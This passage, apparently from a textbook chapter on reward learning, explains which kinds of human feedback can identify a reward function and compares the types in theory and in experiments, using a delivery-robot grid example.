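The table shows which changes to the reward function cannot be detected even with unlimited data. "Noisy" means the person follows the Boltzmann model with a known β. A fragment is any stretch of a trajectory, and a full trajectory begins in one of the task's starting states. The table omits rewards for steps that can never happen, because no source of feedback can reveal them.

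| Data | Invisible changes | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of full trajectories | shaping with potential 0 in every starting state | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | none | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | shaping with equal potentials in all starting states | yes |
| Errorless comparisons of fragments | scaling, and in some environments any order-preserving change | not always |
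| Errorless comparisons of full trajectories | scaling, shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and sometimes more | not always |
| Errorless comparisons of gambles over full trajectories | scaling, and shaping with equal potentials in all starting states | yes |
| Noisy demonstrations | shaping and redistribution | yes |
| Optimal demonstrations | every optimality-preserving change | yes |

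The first row has a short proof. Suppose two rewards agree on the return of every full trajectory. Pick a state s and one way of reaching it. Whatever the robot does after s, the two total returns agree, so the returns from s onwards can differ only by an amount that depends on s, which is the potential.

Optimal demonstrations leave by far the most freedom. To build a reward that fits them, choose any value Ψ(s) for each state. Then give the best actions exactly the expected reward that achieves this value, and give every other action less:

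expected value of [r′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality only for the best actions.

The demonstrations don't limit how much worse the other actions are. The result also assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes every action that is tied for best. Without this assumption, an action the demonstrator never took could be just as good, so the zero reward fits the demonstrations again. If the demonstrator never visits some reachable states, the rewards there are almost unconstrained, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave the demonstrated path.

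Skalse and colleagues don't cover corrections or stops, but the shaping formula applies to them too. Corrections and stops each compare trajectories that start in the same state, so −Φ(s₀) cancels, and in tasks that never end they reveal nothing about the potential. Comparisons of full trajectories can reveal slightly more, namely that two starting states have different potentials.

### Noise and gambles

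We can learn more from noisy comparisons than from errorless ones. Suppose we ask the person to choose between a step onto the carpet, worth −3, and no step at all. Someone who never errs always declines the step, so we learn only that its reward is negative. Someone with β = 1 declines it about 95 percent of the time, and the log-odds of declining are 3, the size of the penalty. With fragments of every length, we can measure the reward of every possible step this way.

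This advantage depends on the Boltzmann formula being exactly right and on comparing fragments of different lengths. Skalse and colleagues caution that under many other kinds of noise, comparisons don't reveal the sizes of reward differences. Knox and colleagues pointed out that if all fragments have the same length, comparisons can't detect a constant bonus per step.

The sizes of returns matter, as well as their ranking, when results depend on chance. The door in the earlier example is open 80 percent of the time. The trip has a return of 8 if the door is open and 2 if it is closed, while the detour always has a return of 4. A person who makes no errors ranks the open-door trip first, the detour second and the closed-door trip last. A false reward that adds a penalty of 30 for finding the door closed gives returns of 8, 4 and −28, so the ranking is the same. But under this false reward,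 trying the door has an average return of 0.8, so the robot takes the detour. Trying the door has a true average return of 6.8, so taking the detour loses 2.8 on average.

We can avoid the problem by asking whether the person would prefer the detour or a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the short trip and a 20 percent chance of the long one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that consistent preferences between gambles determine the returns except for their zero and their unit. Skalse and colleagues show that these preferences therefore determine the reward function except for scaling and shaping with equal potentials in the starting states.

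### When actions lead somewhere else

The last column of the table assumes that the robot acts in the environment where it learned. Redistribution is harmless there but can be very harmful elsewhere. Suppose the learned reward adds 7.5 when the door is open and subtracts 30 when it is closed. These adjustments average zero in the original environment, so no demonstration there can reveal them. If the door later starts to stick and is open only half the time, they average −11.25. The robot then takes the detour, although trying the door is still worth 5 on average and the detour only 4.

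This can happen with any action whose outcome probabilities change. Let x and y be the additions for an open and a closed door. To stay invisible in the old environment and change the expected reward by L in the new one, they must satisfy

0.8x + 0.2y = 0 and 0.5x + 0.5y = L.

These equations have a solution for every L because the two sets of probabilities differ. The expected reward of trying the door in the new environment can therefore take any value. Skalse and colleagues prove this for all state-action pairs at once, and the result applies to any data calculated from the Q-function, including optimal and noisy demonstrations. Exact returns of individual trips don't have this weakness, because they would show the extra 7.5.

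The result also requires a reward that depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible. Many algorithms use such rewards, but using them assumes that the person cares how an action turns out only because of what happens later. Restricting the reward this way doesn't remove all shaping. In a room without chance, the state and action determine the next state, so a table of rewards for state-action pairs can still include shaping terms from any potential. These terms no longer cancel in another room where the same action leads to a different state.

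Combining feedback types helps if each can reveal something the others miss. Skalse and colleagues find that most types miss similar information within one environment, so they suggest collecting data from several.

### Which type leaves the smallest region?

Larian and colleagues compare four types of feedback for linear rewards and people who never err. Each type requires one trajectory, ξ⁺, to be at least as good as another, ξ⁻, but for different pairs:

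- **Comparisons:** every pair in which ξ⁺ has a higher true return.
- **Demonstrations:** every optimal ξ⁺ with every ξ⁻ from the same starting state.
- **Corrections:** every pair from the same starting state, with the corrected trajectory as ξ⁺.
- **Stops:** every halted trajectory as ξ⁺ with its full version as ξ⁻.

The formulas for corrections and stops also need the condition that ξ⁺ really is at least as good as ξ⁻. Without it, the formula for corrections would include every pair in both directions and force all trajectories from the same starting state to tie.

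Larian and colleagues claim that the region left by comparisons lies strictly inside each of the other three and has a smaller volume. The first half of the proof is that every demonstration, correction or stop is equivalent to some comparison, so a complete set of comparisons includes all their constraints.

The second half is to find a comparison that the other type of feedback doesn't imply. Demonstrations don't show which of two suboptimal trajectories is better, and corrections never compare trajectories from different starting states. A stop compares two versions of one trajectory, so its constraint can involve only the features along that trajectory.

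In room one, this is the difference between the 44 percent of the rectangle left by the detour demonstration and the 21.9 percent left by the complete ordering.

In a small grid with two features, Larian and colleagues found that comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. (With only a few items of feedback, demonstrations did best.)

### Where the ranking breaks down

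The paper's appendix adds an assumption missing from the main text: there must be at least one comparison that the other type of feedback doesn't imply. Several simple cases violate this assumption.

All four routes in room one start in the same place, so unlimited corrections can produce the complete ordering, and both types of feedback leave 21.9 percent.

Having two starting states doesn't guarantee a difference either. If we add the second starting spot from the demonstration example, corrections within each spot now leave 10 percent of the rectangle. Comparing routes from different spots doesn't narrow it further, because every such comparison follows from the constraints we already have.

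**Two options.** If a room offers only two routes, demonstrating the better one already gives the complete ordering.

**Stops.** The argument about features along one trajectory doesn't prove the claim for stops on its own, because unlimited stops cover all trajectories and together may involve every feature. The proof also needs the assumption in the appendix. There is a large difference in room one, but for another reason. Finishing any route is better than standing still, so a person who never errs never presses the button, and stops rule out none of the rectangle. If each decision not to press it also counts as feedback, we learn that all three delivery routes are better than stay. That leaves 40 percent of the rectangle, slightly less than the demonstration leaves.

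Ties cause a more serious problem because they can reverse the result, so that comparisons leave a larger region than demonstrations. Suppose the person has c = 4/3, so detour and across both have the optimal return of 4. An unlimited set of optimal demonstrations includes both routes. Each must be at least as good as the other, so 3c = 4m, and the region shrinks to a line with no area. By definition, comparisons include only pairs in which one trajectory is strictly better, so the tie adds no constraint. The remaining comparisons give c between 1 and 1.5 and d ≥ c + 7, which is 5.9 percent of the rectangle.

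The appendix suggests checking that the demonstrations don't imply the order of some pair of suboptimal trajectories. This example passes that check, because the demonstrations don't imply that edge beats stay, but it fails the formal version of the assumption, which requires a region of positive volume. The containment is restored if the person can report ties and we encode them as equalities. But both regions then have zero volume, so comparisons no longer have an advantage in volume.

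The ranking is therefore reliable as a statement that complete comparisons, including ties, never reveal less. Whether they reveal more depends on the room.

### One room may not be enough

Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave an ambiguity that another environment would remove. The theorem uses the span of the feature differences that an environment can produce, which is everything we can build by adding and scaling them. If a second environment adds a new direction to the span, some reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not all possible feedback from the second.

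The proof constructs such a reward. Suppose the first room is a version of room one where the robot must deliver, and in the second room it may either deliver or stay.

1. In the first room, all routes deliver, so every feature difference has a 0 for delivery. The span covers only carpet cells and moves.
2. In the second room, the difference between detour and stay is (1, 0, −8), which is outside that span.
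3. Subtracting the part that the first room already covers leaves (1, 0, 0). This direction is perpendicular to every feature difference in the first room.
4. Changing the true weights along it gives (12 − ε, 2, 1). Every comparison in the first room has the same result as before. But in the second room, the detour's lead over stay is 4 − ε, which is negative when ε is greater than 4.

For instance, d = 7 fits everything the person could tell us in the first room, but in the second room it makes the robot stay put, which loses 4.

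A new direction is sufficient for this kind of ambiguity but not necessary. The four routes of room one span all three directions, yet their complete ordering leaves 21.9 percent of the rectangle, because a finite number of inequalities can leave a wide cone even when they involve every feature. In room two, the person prefers the crossing to the detour, which gives c ≤ 3m. This comparison reduces the region to 13.9 percent, although it adds no new direction to the span.

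Teaching the robot in a second grid doesn't always narrow down the reward further. In one pair of grids, Larian and colleagues found that every reward consistent with all the optimal demonstrations in the first grid was also consistent with those in the second, but not the other way round. After teaching in the first grid, demonstrations in the second would therefore rule out no further rewards. In a sample of 200 small layouts, the region of rewards that remained possible was typically larger when more cells had the second of the two features, because the optimal trajectories then differed less in their features.

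### When the ambiguity does harm

After the demonstration in room one, the weights d = 10, c = 1.4 and m = 1 are still feasible. They make the detour the best route, so a robot that uses them behaves perfectly there. But if a cupboard blocks the detour, across has a return of 1.8 under these weights and edge has 1.6, so the robot drives across the carpet. Under the true weights, across has a return of 2 and edge has 3, so the person loses 1.

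Other feasible rewards do worse. With d = 9 and c = 5, neither remaining route seems worth taking, so the robot stays put and the person loses 3. About 78 percent of the region left by the demonstration leads to the edge route, 18 percent to staying put and 4 percent to going across. An algorithm that picks an arbitrary feasible reward could produce any of these three outcomes.

The complete ordering of room one removes this problem, because it shows which route is second best. If we know how the person ranks all the routes, we can close any of them and still pick the best one left. The ranking doesn't help with routes that room one never contained, such as the crossing in room two. More than a third of the rewards that fit the complete ordering have c above 3 and would send the robot on the detour in room two.

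Skalse and colleagues ask only whether feedback is sufficient for a purpose. Lazzati and Metelli object that this test doesn't distinguish a trivial loss from a disastrous one, so they measure the worst-case loss. One of the purposes they list is planning in an environment with different dynamics. The table gives the smallest worst-case regret for a robot that has to commit to one route.

| Feedback | Rectangle left | Room one, detour blocked | Room two |
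|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the detour | 44% | 4 | 1.67 |
| Complete ordering of room one | 21.9% | 0 | 1.5 |
| The same, plus crossing over detour in room two | 13.9% | 0 | 0 |

The complete ordering halves the region but barely improves the guarantee in room two. The area that remains is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the ambiguity can do. That harm depends on whether the robot's best choice differs across the remaining rewards.

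Even the last row doesn't guarantee good behaviour everywhere. From the second starting spot, the right route depends on whether c is above or below 2.5, and c can still be anywhere from 1.5 to 3, so the best we can guarantee from there is a loss of at most 1. Each new room can involve a different trade-off, so with enough different rooms we could determine c/m and d/m as precisely as we like, leaving only the scale unknown.

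### Features missing from the model

That conclusion assumes that the three features capture everything the person cares about. Suppose they also care about something that the model leaves out, such as noise near a sleeping baby. If two routes have the same delivery, carpet cells and moves, but only one passes the baby, the person has a clear preference between them. Their feature difference is zero, so the constraint becomes

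w·0 ≥ 0.

Every weight vector satisfies this constraint, so the preference has no effect, however often the person repeats it. Comparisons in more rooms don't help either, because no feature difference in any room has an entry for noise.

When the features do differ, the constraints attribute the effect of the noise to something else. Suppose the baby sleeps near both the edge and the detour in room one, and passing it costs 2.5. The true returns are then 2 for across, 1.5 for detour, 0.5 for edge and 0 for stay. The person ranks the routes accordingly and never errs, which gives

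- across over detour: 3c ≤ 4m
- detour over edge: c ≥ m
- edge over stay: d ≥ c + 7m

With m = 1, c must be between 1 and 4/3, and 3.9 percent of the rectangle remains. The constraints are consistent and the region is small, but the true value, c = 2, is outside it. Once the baby sleeps elsewhere, the robot still drives across the carpet, although the detour is now better by 2.

A missing feature sometimes makes the constraints contradict each other. If the baby sleeps only near the detour, the person demonstrates the edge route, which leaves the feasible set empty. The analyst then knows that something is wrong, but a person who never noticed the detour could produce the same contradiction.

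A missing feature is worse than one with an unknown weight. In the wet paint example earlier, the model had a feature for paint but no information about its penalty, so the robot could plan for the worst case. It can't do that for noise, because the model has no noise feature, and every reward the robot considers gives a quiet route and a noisy one the same score if their other features match.

A richer model, such as a neural network that takes the whole room as input, could represent the noise, but it could also represent a reward given on departure and many other rewards that fit the same feedback. Using few features removes much of this ambiguity by assuming that no other features matter. Feedback can contradict this assumption but never confirm it, because a feature that had no effect in any of the rooms so far may matter in the next one.

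## Which feedback to ask for, and how the encodings perform

People can give only a limited amount of feedback, so an analyst has to decide what to ask for. The information-gain rule for choosing comparisons also works for choosing between types of feedback. Jeon and colleagues have the robot calculate each type's expected information gain and ask for the type with the highest gain.

Jeon and colleagues mention that feedback types differ in what they require, such as the person's time, and that the rule can easily include this. The simplest way is to divide the gain by the minutes needed.

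This example assumes that all rewards in room one's rectangle are equally likely and that the person never errs. A demonstration will show detour (44 percent of the rectangle), stay (37 percent) or across (19 percent), so its expected information gain is 1.50 bits. The best comparison, "edge or stay?", splits the rectangle almost in half and gains 1.00 bit. On average, 37 percent of the rectangle remains possible after the demonstration and 50 percent after the comparison. But if a demonstration takes a minute and a comparison takes ten seconds, comparisons gain four times as much information per minute. Demonstrations are the better choice only if they take less than one and a half times as long as comparisons.

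The best type of feedback to ask for changes as feedback comes in. After the person has demonstrated the detour, repeating that demonstration adds no information, because every remaining reward function predicts the same route. A demonstration from the second starting spot adds 0.90 bits, and the comparison "across or stay?" adds 0.995 bits.

Information gain counts all uncertainty equally, including uncertainty that doesn't affect what the robot does. Suppose the robot will work in room two next. Asking "crossing or detour?" in room two gains 0.994 bits, slightly less than asking "across or stay?" in room one, so the rule selects the room-one question. But the room-two question would settle which route the robot should take in room two. The room-one question leaves the worst-case regret at 1.67 whatever the answer. If we know where the robot will work, we should choose questions by how much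 they reduce regret.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons in eight 25-by-25 grid worlds, four for teaching and four for testing. Each cell's features were its red, green and blue values. A simulated person with one of 50 true rewards answered up to ten questions without errors.

Demonstrations revealed a lot at first but soon stopped helping. Comparisons took longer but eventually revealed more. When the robot could ask for either, it did best by starting with demonstrations and using comparisons later for fine-tuning. This mixture led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than comparisons alone. Two earlier projects, on motion planning and Atari games, had used the same order, chosen by hand.

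The experiment measured the size of the feasible set instead of information gain. It used the average size of the set that would remain after a demonstration, but the size after the less helpful answer to a comparison, which slightly favours demonstrations. In room one, "edge or stay?" leaves 52.5 percent after the less helpful answer and 50 percent on average.

Each question also counted equally, however long a person would take to answer it. This matters more, because demonstrating usually takes longer than clicking on one of two routes. The result supports using demonstrations first when the number of questions is limited, but not necessarily when the person's time is limited.

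### Effort and mistakes

People also make more mistakes with some types of feedback than with others. If the person in room one demonstrates with β = 1, the expected gain of a demonstration falls from 1.50 to about 1.1 bits, barely more than the 1.00 bit from an error-free comparison. Ghosal and colleagues also found demonstrations less reliable than comparisons, but they deliberately made demonstrating hard, so we can't infer from their study how large the difference usually is.

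Feedback can take more time to give than it appears to. Stopping a robot takes one press of a button, but somebody has to watch until it does something worth stopping. If the robot behaves well nine times out of ten, the person watches ten runs, on average, for each stop. Comparing recorded clips avoids the waiting, though the person still has to watch both clips.

The experiments in this section, by Jeon and colleagues, Larian and colleagues and Metz and colleagues, all use software in place of people. They count questions, rooms or labels, and none measures a person's time or effort. A type of feedback that gains half as much per item is still the better choice if people can give it three times as fast. An analyst who wants to use these results should therefore run a small trial with each type, recording how long each item takes and estimating β from tasks with a known reward.

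The language model tests described earlier, which pitted ratings against comparisons, did use real annotators, and the type of feedback made only a small difference.

### When the person chooses the type

So far the analyst has chosen the type of feedback. If the person chooses it, Jeon and colleagues treat this as another choice to learn from, which they call a meta-choice. They model it in two stages:

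1. The person picks a type. The probability of type i is proportional to exp(β₀ × the expected reward of the trajectory they would get by using it).
2. The person picks an option within that type, according to the usual Boltzmann model.

The coefficient β₀ sets how reliably people pick the best type of feedback. It is separate from the β for each type because someone may know that a correction is the right response but still push the robot clumsily. The probability of a piece of feedback is the probability that the person picks its type, multiplied by the probability that they give that feedback once they have picked the type.

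Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot or switch it off as it moved through a grid with lava. One version of the robot used only the feedback itself, while the other also used the person's choice of feedback type. At β₀ = 0 the two did equally well, because the simulated person picked types at random. As β₀ increased, the second version did increasingly better than the first. But the simulated person followed exactly the model that the second version used, so the experiment shows how much information the choice could contain without testing whether real people's choices are that informative.

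The inference can fail when one kind of feedback takes more effort than another. In the earlier example, treating the stop on the across route as a deliberate choice over steering gave d ≤ 5m. If steering would have taken the person as much extra effort as k moves, the constraint weakens to d ≤ 5m + k. The true d is 12, so k would have to be at least 7 for the constraint to allow the true weights. If the person simply pressed the nearest button, a constraint with a small allowance for effort would still exclude them.

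The choice of feedback type is uninformative when the analyst makes it. Someone who gives a demonstration because the robot asked for one hasn't rejected other types of feedback. The data should therefore record who chose the type and which others were available.

### Five questions of one type

Larian and colleagues compared feedback types using small amounts of feedback in a 2-by-3 grid with two features. They drew random feedback of each type and measured the share of possible weight vectors that remained. With five items of each type, demonstrations left the smallest share, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops.

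They then varied the budget from 1 to 20 items, repeating each setting 100 times:

- **Demonstrations** left only a narrow wedge after one item and hardly narrowed it further.
- **Comparisons** started with a wide region but kept shrinking it. They came close to demonstrations at 15 to 20 items.
- **Corrections and stops** soon stopped helping and still left wide regions after 20 items.

Demonstrations have a large advantage in this count because each one gives many inequalities. Corrections and stops can compare only certain pairs of routes, so a new one often cuts the region in nearly the same direction as earlier ones.

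In Larian and colleagues' measurements, demonstrations left the smallest region on average at every budget up to 20. Comparisons overtake them only in the calculation for unlimited feedback. The paper describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations when the budget grows, but the measurements don't show this.

Random selection also puts comparisons at a disadvantage. In room one, a random comparison might be "detour or edge?", which removes only 20 percent of the rectangle if the person picks detour. A robot that chooses its questions would start with "edge or stay?" and remove about half. The experiment is therefore better evidence about feedback that arrives by chance than about carefully chosen questions.

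### Choosing rooms and feedback together

A single room may leave ambiguity that no amount of feedback there can remove, so the analyst also has to choose where to collect it. Larian and colleagues treat this as a set-cover problem, in which we try to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), works as follows:

1. List every distinct constraint that the available feedback could produce in any of the training rooms.
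2. Pick the room that covers the most constraints on the list. Keep adding the room that covers the most of those still uncovered, until the chosen rooms cover them all.
3. Within those rooms, pick the item of feedback that covers the most constraints, and continue in the same way until the items cover the whole list.

Picking the largest contribution each time is called a greedy method. It doesn't always find the smallest solution, but for a list of n constraints it uses at most 1 + ln n times as many sets as necessary at each stage. HSCOT is designed to minimise the number of rooms first and items second, which makes sense if preparing a room takes much longer than answering a question.

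In the delivery robot example, we can treat the second starting spot as a third room, alongside rooms one and two. If we allow only comparisons, room one gives six distinct constraints. The other two rooms each add two new ones, because all three rooms share the constraint d ≥ 8m. HSCOT would therefore use all three rooms and ten comparisons.

But three of these comparisons are enough. With m = 1, they are edge over across (c ≥ 1.5), across over stay (d ≥ 3c + 4), and the carpet route over the bare floor from the second starting spot (c ≤ 2.5). Together they imply the other seven and leave 10 percent of the rectangle, so room two is unnecessary. The description of HSCOT mentions removing duplicate constraints from the list but not implied ones. Implied constraints may have been removed in the experiments anyway, since the small number of rooms used suggests the lists were short.

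HSCOT also requires the true weights, because they determine whether a comparison would produce c ≥ 1.5 or c ≤ 1.5. It is therefore for a teacher who already knows the reward and wants to convey it efficiently. A robot that doesn't know the reward has to use a rule like Jeon and colleagues', which averages over the possible answers. HSCOT could still help a developer who can calculate the intended reward in simulation and wants to know which rooms are worth building.

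### Grid worlds and lava mazes

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 grid worlds of 6 by 6 cells and on 50 lava mazes. They held out ten of each for testing and repeated the experiment ten times with new environments. In the mazes, the reward weights were −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. The baseline, uniform teaching, used the same number of feedback items but picked them at random across the environments. For both HSCOT and the baseline, a maximum-margin method then inferred the reward from the feedback.

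With HSCOT, the robot had zero regret in the held-out grid worlds for every type of feedback, and close to zero in the held-out mazes. Uniform teaching left more regret in both and covered only a small part of the list of constraints. HSCOT covered the whole list, but it is designed to, so the held-out results are more informative. The test rooms came from the same generator as the training rooms, so these results don't show how well the learned reward would work in a different kind of room.

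The table shows the average number of rooms each method used.

| Feedback | Grid worlds: HSCOT | Grid worlds: uniform | Lava mazes: HSCOT | Lava mazes: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Averaged over the two domains, HSCOT used 4.9 rooms for demonstrations and uniform teaching used 6.2. This difference is small, and for corrections in the mazes there is almost none. So the reduction in regret must come mostly from which rooms and items HSCOT picked, rather than how many rooms it used.

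Under uniform teaching in the mazes, stops worked better than comparisons, although stops had come last in the small grid. The simulated person tended to stop the robot just before it entered the lava, so the stops gave information about the largest weight, the one on lava. Two random routes seldom differ in how much lava they touch, so most random comparisons gave no information about that weight. A comparison between a route through lava and a route around it would have given the same information as a stop, but random selection rarely produced one.

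Stops were less successful when HSCOT chose the feedback. In maps of all 50 mazes, average regret is zero for comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, but 0.188 for stops. Stops seem useful for learning about obvious dangers but much less useful for learning about the remaining trade-offs.

### Six types in ten tasks

These experiments use linear rewards with a few features. Metz and colleagues instead trained neural networks on six types of simulated feedback in ten tasks. In six tasks, simulated bodies learned to run, walk, hop or swim. In another, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and the other three involved driving.

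The researchers collected clips from 20 stages in the training of expert agents, so the data included clumsy and skilled behaviour. They created 10,000 labels for each feedback type in each task. The labels were about clips of up to 50 steps, except for the two descriptive types.

| Type | What one simulated label contains |
|---|---|
| Rating | which of ten equal bins the clip's return falls into |
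| Comparison | which of two clips has the higher return |
| Correction | an expert's clip that starts from the same state as the original and beats it |
| Demonstration | an expert's clip, preferred to random behaviour |
| Description | the average true reward of a group of similar state-action pairs |
| Feature preference | which of two such groups has the higher average reward |

The researchers trained a separate network on each type of feedback. A new agent then learned the task using only that network's rewards, and the researchers measured the agent's true return. They repeated this with five feedback datasets and random seeds.

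In three tasks, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and feature preferences generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer. Other types often matched or beat comparisons, which Metz and colleagues see as challenging the assumption that comparisons are the best type.

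### Why descriptions did so well

The simulated descriptions provide a very generous amount of information. Metz and colleagues grouped up to 500,000 state-action pairs into 10,000 clusters of about 50 pairs each on average, so the network received the approximate value of the reward function at 10,000 points spread over the data.

A rating contains far less information than a description of a single move's reward, because it only places the total reward of up to 50 steps in one of ten bins. The network then has to infer which steps contributed to that total. For the delivery robot, three descriptions of single moves would be enough to recover all the weights. A move on bare floor has a reward of −1, a move onto carpet −3, and a delivering move on bare floor 11, which gives m = 1, c = 2 and d = 12.

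A person could hardly provide such labels, because the state of a simulated runner is a list of joint angles and speeds, and the person would have to put a number on the average of about 50 similar lists, thousands of times. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be challenging, and they point to earlier work on asking people about clusters of states. The good results show that accurate information about individual steps is valuable, but not that people can supply it.

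Simulation also made other types of feedback easier. The researchers left out comparisons between clips with nearly equal returns, which people would find hardest to answer.

In a test with fewer labels, comparisons remained relatively effective, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably worse. The test may underestimate descriptions, because the researchers kept a random sample of the 10,000 small clusters instead of forming fewer, larger ones that would still cover all the data. But people are likely to give dozens of descriptions rather than thousands, so results with little feedback matter more in practice.

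### Noise

Metz and colleagues also added errors to the labels. The errors generally affected descriptions the least, both in how closely the learned reward matched the true one and in how well the trained agents performed. The match worsened more sharply for ratings and comparisons. Rewards learned from demonstrations matched the true reward less closely to begin with, but the errors affected them less.

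The same noise level means something different for each type of feedback, so it's hard to compare the types fairly here. For comparisons, the researchers added noise to the returns before the software decided which clip was better, so the noise mostly reversed close decisions. They point out that this misses careless clicks and misread questions. For demonstrations, they altered the recorded states and actions without running the task again, whereas a real mistake would also have changed everything that happened afterwards.

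Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise stops the network from giving too much weight to pairs of nearly equal clips. That may be true, but the tests used only three random seeds per noise level, and results in such tasks can vary a lot between seeds.

### A close match can still lead to bad behaviour

Metz and colleagues found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward poorly predicts how well agents perform, so checking it is not a reliable substitute for training an agent. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but the agents did badly. In Humanoid, the agents came close to expert performance even though the correlations were lower, particularly for demonstrations.

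The delivery robot shows how a strong correlation can mislead. Suppose the learned weights are (12, 1.3, 1) instead of the person's weights, (12, 2, 1). Over the steps of the four routes in room one, the two rewards have a correlation above 0.99, because the large reward for delivery dominates both. But under the learned weights, the "across" route has a return of 4.1 and the "detour" route has 4, so the robot drives over the carpet, and the return under the person's weights is 2 lower than it would be on the detour. Conversely, potential shaping can lower the correlation without changing the best route, because it can change the reward of almost every step.

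A neural network's rewards may also be badly wrong for behaviour that nobody recorded. The correlation covers only recorded behaviour, but an agent can try other things. Analysts should therefore train an agent on the learned reward and look at what it does, preferably in several environments.

### Combining the networks

Metz and colleagues also tried using all six types of feedback at once. They standardised each network's rewards to put them on the same scale, then averaged them. In another version, networks that were more certain about a step counted for more in the average. Each network contained several overlapping sub-networks, and they measured certainty by how closely these agreed.

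In HalfCheetah, the combination of feedback types did as well as the best single type and much better than the average type. In Walker2d, it did no better than the average type and sometimes worse. Agreement between sub-networks may not be a reliable sign of accuracy, since they all learn from the same labels and can make the same mistake.

Leaving out a weak type of feedback may work better than including everything. In a preliminary experiment with five types in HalfCheetah, every pair without corrections, the weakest single type, produced better agents than either of its members alone. Groups of three also improved when corrections were left out. An analyst wouldn't know in advance which type is weakest for a new task, so they would have to set aside some feedback to test which combination works best.
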